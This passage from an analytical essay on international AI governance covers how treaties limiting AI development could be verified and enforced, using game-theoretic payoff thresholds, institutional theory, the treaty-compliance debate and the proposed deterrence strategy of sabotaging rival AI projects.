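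Another difference is that the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls as algorithms improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, so a plutonium limit set decades ago still makes sense. If the computing power needed halved every year, a system that required 10,000 chips at the start of an agreement would require 1,250 after three years and about 310 after five. The 10,000 chips missing from the records would therefore become more dangerous each year, even if the hardware stayed the same.

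MIRI's draft lets its technical body change the limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous. Such a change lasts 30 days unless the council objects. Amendments at the IAEA take much longer, and its members still have not ratified those from 1999. But each time the limits are lowered, more and smaller sites come under inspection, and many of them will belong to hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses. The inspectorate would become more expensive and more intrusive.

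Civilian use already makes a data center harder to inspect than a nuclear plant, which is one reason Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their "dead zone". The privacy-preserving checks are meant to move AI out of that zone by letting inspectors recognize forbidden training without seeing everything else.

Governments could avoid some of this by setting limits on things that are easy to observe. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by whether they need little or no access to the suspected country, its permission to inspect, or special rules for hardware. A cap on the number or size of large data centers would be the closest equivalent to the limits on missile launchers in SALT I. It would need fewer inspections than a rule about training, but it would hold back medicine, research and commerce, and it would apply equally to a country that trains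 dangerous models and one that translates documents.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* concludes that, with the right preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear agreements overcame. The comparison focuses on AI that depends on thousands of highly specialized chips, and the conclusion is most convincing while that remains true. Harack and colleagues assume that training can spread across small sites, which is a reasonable precaution in case that dependence ends.

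### States that stay outside

An agreement between the United States and China could fail because of a country that never signed it. MIRI's researchers take this risk seriously because they believe that a single superintelligence, whoever built it, could kill everyone. An outsider might race to build one, host a secret project for a member, recruit the members' researchers, or keep improving algorithms until its few chips were enough. Companies based there could undercut competitors that pay for compliance, and those competitors would then lobby their own governments against the agreement.

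Outsiders also burden the coalition even when they do nothing wrong, because members have to monitor them. This burden is heaviest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the expense. MIRI wants the large economies to bear most of the expense at first, so that smaller countries can join cheaply later.

The draft relies above all on denying outsiders advanced chips. Members would not export the chips or the machines that make them, and they would check that nobody outside was using their data centers remotely. As a hypothetical example, if ten outsiders each had a 1% chance a year of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one succeeded within five years would be about 39%. Persuading half of them to join would lower it to 22%, if those that joined complied. If denying chips to all ten instead cut each one's chance to 0.1% a year, the overall chance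 would fall to about 5%.

MIRI would combine this with inducements. Members would get access to the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and poorer countries would get technical help. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. They would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, equip or provide training for banned research anywhere. Researchers who gave up such work could take paid jobs on safer projects, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

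MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments can treat a country that pursues a forbidden technology. Both examples are discouraging. North Korea built its bomb despite severe sanctions, and inspectors in Iran lost access to the material they most wanted to find because of the attacks on its nuclear sites. The system for limiting nuclear weapons has survived North Korea's bomb, but in MIRI's view the world would not survive a single failure to prevent superintelligence.

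Denying chips works only if the main producers cooperate, and at present the United States, one of the two proposed founding members, is denying its most advanced chips to the other, China. Bessent said in November that the best Nvidia chip China could buy under license was the second-tier H200, and that Washington had curtailed Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. He also said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

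These controls slow China down, but they also give it a strong reason to build a supply chain that foreign inspectors can't audit. If it succeeds, an agreement that includes China could still control most of the world's chips, but it would need access to Chinese factories and the records of a few Western and Asian companies. An agreement without China would lose its main means of enforcement. MIRI advises governments to start building the coalition now, because progress in algorithms and hardware makes a secret project easier every year.

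### Whether the rivals would sign

American policy in 2026 gives little sign that enforceable limits on AI are close. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent calls the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. China is more willing to discuss coordination, but it has not publicly offered to let anyone inspect its data centers either.

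*If you can't trust then verify* argues that rivals can make a deal without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union made nuclear weapons agreements for decades while each expected the other to cheat if it could. The essay explains a draft by the researcher Cankaya for checking what happens inside a rival's data center. The design assumes distrust from the start, so each side would rely on equipment it had checked itself rather than on the other's promises.

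This is a good answer to a government that wants restraint but fears being cheated, though it doesn't persuade one that expects to win. Under Gan's payoff formulas, the choice depends heavily on what leaders believe. A country that is certain to win an open race, but sees a 40% risk of catastrophe, gets 2.2 from racing and 2.5 from mutual restraint, so it should want an agreement. If it puts the risk at 20%, certain victory is worth 3.2. At that risk, it would refuse an even split if it expected to win more than about 78% of strategic control by racing. Better monitoring would not change its estimate of the danger or its confidence in winning.

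Better monitoring can still change what leaders are willing to consider. Harack and colleagues argue that new ways of checking missiles near the end of the Cold War widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections by then, so the technology was probably not enough by itself, but their change of mind might not have led to a treaty without it. Leaders who become alarmed about AI may not have years to wait for monitoring equipment.

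Some cooperation could begin before any country accepts a limit. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could go first to build trust. A US state can't sign a treaty, but it could require its companies to test checks that a treaty might later use. Shih and colleagues want research on verification that both countries trust. The joint technical tests Daley recommends would be a natural start. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could approve joint tests without agreeing to slow down.

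## What institutional analysis adds to game theory, and what it assumes

Designs for AI verification bodies consist mostly of rules about who inspects, who judges and what happens after a breach. Game theorists ask whether anyone would have reason to follow those rules. Scholars of institutions disagree about whether that question is part of studying an institution or a later step.

### Rules of the game, or part of the game

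The economist Douglass North defined institutions as the rules of the game in a society. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, explain that scholars who follow North study how people choose the rules and treat enforcement separately, usually as a cost. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, finds that this approach does little to explain where rules come from or why they last, and does not account for people breaking them.

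The political scientist Randall Calvert and the economic historian Avner Greif see an institution as an equilibrium of a larger game, in which police, judges and inspectors are players too. People follow a rule, and enforcers enforce it, because of how they expect others to react. Calvert even wrote that there is "no separate animal that we can identify as an institution". Greif defines an institution as a system of beliefs, norms and expectations that produces regular behavior. Each person takes these as given, although everyone's combined behavior sustains them.

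Greif and Kingston illustrate the difference with the highways of Massachusetts, where the speed limit is 65 miles per hour and most drivers ignore it. The police sometimes stop a car doing 85 but never one doing 68. This pattern comes from what drivers and police expect of each other, not from the written rule. Treaties can have an unwritten tolerance too. If governments routinely overlook small violations, the effective limit is higher than the one in the text.

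Shepsle's example is the United States Senate. Its rules carry over from one Congress to the next, and senators need a two-thirds vote to end debate on changing them. But a majority leader could declare the Senate a new body that is free to choose its own rules, and a simple majority could uphold the declaration. Shepsle concludes that a self-governing group cannot commit itself to its own rules, because "there is no bond to post, no hostage to give". States that jointly run an inspectorate have the same problem. They could post a bond with an outsider, as in the deposit schemes, but that leaves open why the outsider would hand the money over.

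### Reading the same ratio twice

The ratio (T − C)/(T − R), about 0.32 in the running example, is both the minimum discount factor δ that sustains restraint without an inspector and the minimum detection probability p that sustains it with one. The two thresholds are equal because a cheat's payoff in both games is a weighted average of T and R. The weight on R is δ in the repeated game, where it is the share of total value that comes from later periods, and p in the inspection game. When that weight reaches 0.32, cheating no longer brings a gain, because its payoff is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff from restraint.

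The two readings can also be combined. Suppose that the game repeats, and that at the end of each period a breakout has a probability p of coming to light, after which both sides race forever. Restraint then holds if

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C) / [δ(C − R)].

| Discount factor per period | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|
| 0.32 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.7 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

Patient rivals can manage with poor information, and impatient ones need good information. Below a δ of 0.32 no inspector can help in this version, because the finding comes only after the cheat has collected T once. An inspector who reports within the response window prevents even that first gain, so p alone is enough. (Like the earlier thresholds, the table assumes that a late finding still puts the rivals back on level terms.)

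If an institution is a set of rules, the analysis can treat the inspector as just a parameter. Fudenberg and Koh treat their embedded evaluator this way. It shortens the lag before a rival sees new capabilities, but it has no payoffs of its own. Their model can therefore show what an honest evaluator is worth to the firms, but it can't explain why the evaluator would be honest.

Treating the inspector as a player brings patience back. Suppose the inspector earns v in every period that the agreement lasts, keeps the post after an honest report, and loses it for good after hiding a breakout. A cheat would pay up to 2.2 (T − R) for one period of silence. The inspector does better to refuse if

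vδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.2.

If δ is 0.9, v has to be at least 0.24, a small part of the 3.0 that the two rivals together gain from restraint in each period. If δ is 0.5, v has to be at least 2.2, most of that gain. If δ is below about 0.42, a cheat could outbid the rivals even if they gave the inspector everything they gain.

An inspectorate therefore reduces the need for patience only if it is more patient than the governments it inspects. A permanent organization with career staff is plausibly more patient than a government that faces an election in two years, but this is less likely if the organization depends on next year's contributions from the governments it inspects.

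Greif and Kingston add that an institution lasts only if events keep confirming the beliefs behind it and newcomers learn those beliefs. Successful deterrence makes this difficult because, without violations, governments don't see whether the enforcer would act. A new government inherits the text of a treaty but not necessarily its predecessor's confidence in the enforcer. A small violation that the enforcer handles promptly might strengthen that confidence more than years without an incident.

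### What each approach takes for granted

Race models and institutional accounts tend to have opposite gaps.

| | Typical race model | Typical institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the enforcer | It already exists, or costs a fixed sum | Years of design, funding and bargaining |
| Evidence | Accurate, though perhaps late | Ambiguous, and open to dispute |
| The parties | Two players who each want one thing | Governments with factions, in a group that may grow |
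| Punishment | Follows from the punisher's own interest | Follows from the rules |
| Joining | Depends on the payoffs | Members are already in place |

The factors that race models omit can change their results considerably. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe how domestic politics shapes the penalties in trade agreements. Leaders know that in a recession an industry may offer them more support for protection than voters will take away. They therefore agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat in an emergency. If a similar emergency in an arms race raised T from 3.2 to 5, the detection probability needed to deter a breakout would rise from 32% to about 63%. A government that expects such emergencies may prefer an inspectorate that would fail to deter it during one.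 This explanation for weak penalties is less flattering than those Koremenos and Guzman give.

Larger groups may also need more formal enforcement. Greif and Kingston report that eBay traders at first relied mainly on feedback from other users to identify cheats. As the site grew in the late 1990s, the company had to add formal rules against fraud and a way to resolve disputes. Two rivals may restrain each other informally, but a race with ten participants probably needs more organization. Another option is to keep the group small. Downs and colleagues suggest that excluding states that would often need to cheat might let the others set and enforce stricter limits, although they say they don't know whether this trade-off is real. An AI agreement could hardly exclude a major developer for being likely to cheat, because the others would most want to restrain that developer.

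The enforcer's running costs can grow too. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that an arbitrator is worth having only while it costs less than the gains from the commitments it makes possible. An arbitrator judging increasingly capable AI systems would have to keep expanding to stay ahead of them. The essay is about agreements between AI systems, but an inspectorate for fast-growing data centers would face much the same pressure.

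Institutional accounts are weakest at explaining why anybody enforces the rules. Greif and Kingston describe a theory by the economist Yoram Barzel in which people create a state to keep order, but first set up a way to overthrow it in case it turns on them. Barzel assumes that this safeguard works, so in Greif and Kingston's words the problem is "merely pushed back one level". A treaty that adds an appeals board to supervise its inspectors has the same problem unless it gives the board a reason to act. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model avoids this by deriving enforcers' effort from what they would lose if cooperation collapsed.

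Institutional accounts also tend not to explain why a powerful state would join. If an agreement's total gains exceed its losses, the winners could in principle compensate the leading state for giving up its lead. Greif and Kingston cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's explanation that this often fails because a group that gives up power cannot rely on the others to keep paying afterward. Game theory is more useful here because it at least involves checking whether each party does better inside the agreement than outside it.

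### Whether treaties cause compliance

Much of this would matter less if states generally kept their agreements anyway. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that it is useful to assume they do. Governments lack the staff to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so officials follow the established rule. The rule usually suits the state, because the state did not have to sign and because years of negotiation between ministries help shape what its officials regard as the national interest. Governments also feel obliged to obey the law.

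Chayes and Chayes attribute most violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or economic and social changes that a government cannot control, rather than to a deliberate decision. They therefore recommend better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect.

They acknowledge that a general tendency to comply is an assumption nobody can prove with statistics. Iraq, for instance, invaded Iran and Kuwait but always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

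Their main example from arms control is the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. They argue that without the treaty, a Soviet defense system would have led to a limited American response, but with it, the same system would have provoked general hostility and ruined cooperation for years. If so, the treaty did affect behavior, but by making the other side's reaction harsher, which is hard to distinguish from the threats in a repeated game.

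Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good and that enforcement is rare. They think this is because most treaties require little. In their analogy, a school board member finds that orchestras in her district make no more mistakes than those in a rival district, although her district has cut rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose which agreements to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

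A treaty's "depth" can be measured by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement, and each punishes a violation by raising its tariffs again for a time. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

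Several well-known arms agreements look shallow by this measure. SALT I froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. The later START treaty cut warheads by about 40% without any provision for punishment, which seems to count against Downs and colleagues. They reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that its past behavior is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. That may be right, but it makes their claim harder to test, since deep agreements often follow political upheaval.

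If Downs and colleagues are right, better enforcement could lower the rate of compliance. Suppose states sign 80 shallow treaties and keep 95% of them. Stronger enforcement then lets them add 20 deep ones, of which they keep 85%. The overall rate falls to 93%, although the states now cooperate more.

### Separating selection from effect

A high compliance rate fits both accounts, so better evidence would come from cases where the rules changed while the parties and their aims stayed much the same.

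The regulation of oil pollution from tankers shows that new rules can change behavior that would otherwise have continued. From 1954 to 1978, international rules capped how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to 30 times the limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring special ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check for in port. Tanker owners had strong reasons not to install them, but compliance became almost perfect. Supporters of the managerial view credit transparency. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because both changes came together, the case cannot show how much each contributed.

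The record is longer for trade, where governments strengthened enforcement in the 1990s when they agreed on deeper liberalization. Previously, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. Under the World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern, but governments that were becoming keener on free trade might have wanted both changes for that reason alone.

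Violations are also informative, because states can choose treaties that are easy to keep but have less control over later temptations to break them. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty demanded a lot, and its members broke it repeatedly. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American ones came closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. Unclear wording or a lack of expertise can't easily explain these excesses.

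Accidents can provide a cleaner test of whether inspections deter cheating. The pandemic stopped New START inspections in 2020, for a reason unrelated to whether either side wanted to cheat. If Russia or the United States had then started to exceed the limits, that would have suggested that inspections had been deterring it. Continued compliance would be harder to interpret, because satellite monitoring continued and could also have deterred cheating. Laboratory experiments such as Yamagishi's assign the rules to groups, so selection can't explain the differences between them.

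The two sides disagree less about transparency than they seem to. Chayes and Chayes argue that likely discovery deters a violation even without sanctions, because it reduces what the violator can expect to gain. In the running example, discovery reduces that gain only if the victim resumes racing. Downs and colleagues count the victim's reaction as enforcement, so part of the dispute is over what the word "enforcement" covers.

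For AI, the difference in depth between agreements matters more than the average compliance rate. A promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions may require little that the two governments weren't already planning, so keeping it would be weak evidence that they could keep a pause. A pause would require both to stop work they badly want to do, and few treaties that deep have lasted without a strong threat to back them.

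### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would leave punishment to the rivals themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those fail, go as far as bombing data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the AI Futures Project's Plan A also relies on such threats.

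This approach has an advantage over an inspectorate because the enforcer is the victim, acting to protect itself, so there is no need to explain why an outsider would step in. It also works against states that never signed an agreement. But it still depends on detection, credibility and control over escalation.

A state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Defenders of the strategy answer that frontier AI needs huge data centers and many employees, which makes it a good target for spies. That is fair for a large training run, but less convincing for an advance in algorithms or a dangerous project inside a data center that also serves ordinary customers. The attack also has to succeed. Suppose the cheat's payoff is 1.0 after a successful attack and 3.2 after a failed one. If only half of all attacks succeed, the chance of detecting a breakout in time has to be 64% to deter cheating,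 instead of the 32% needed when every attack succeeds.

**Credibility.** Attacking a nuclear power's data centers could start a war, so the cheat may doubt that the victim would do it. Suppose the victim can no longer catch up by racing and gets a payoff of 0.6 if it does nothing. An attack has an even chance of restoring its payoff to 2.5, so the expected payoff from attacking is 1.55 before counting the risk of war. If war would lower the victim's payoff by 5, attacking is better than doing nothing only when the chance of war is below 19%. But if the victim regards being overtaken as a catastrophe, with a payoff of −10 instead of 0.6, attacking raises its expected payoff by 6.25 before counting the risk of war, and it would attack even if war were certain.

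Defenders can reasonably reply that the second case is the relevant one, because a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state's survival. They can also say that the threat doesn't have to be certain, as long as a government fears it enough to hold back. But a state that doubts superintelligence is near will find the threat less credible, and it may be the state that most needs deterring.

**Escalation.** The belief that makes the threat credible also makes mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the victim values being overtaken at −10, and an attack has a 40% chance of starting a war that lowers its payoff by 5. If the rival is complying, attacking ends the pause and lowers the victim's average payoff from 2.5 to −1.0. If the rival is breaking out, attacking raises it from −10 to −5.75. The victim therefore does better to attack once it thinks a breakout is about 45% likely, even though the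 rival is still more likely to be complying. A false alarm could then start a war, rather than just restart the race as an inspectorate's false alarm would.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several answers to this. States should agree in advance on a ladder of responses, so that each side understands what an attack means and can stop at a low rung. They should build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should also be open enough about their projects for rivals to tell dangerous work from ordinary commerce, if necessary by allowing inspections by AI systems that protect trade secrets.

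These measures would make sabotage safer, but most need an institution, because somebody has to define dangerous work and a rival has to believe the inspection results. Iran shows how inspections can collapse once attacks begin. A state that expected sabotage might hide its next data center or move it underground.

Sabotage and inspection are therefore only partly alternatives. When an inspectorate finds a violation by a great power, the victim has to respond, and sabotage is one way to do so. A state that relies on sabotage needs reliable findings at least as much, because without them it would have to rely on its own intelligence when deciding whether to attack. In the example, the state would not attack if an inspector's findings lowered the estimated chance of a breakout from 50% to 40%.
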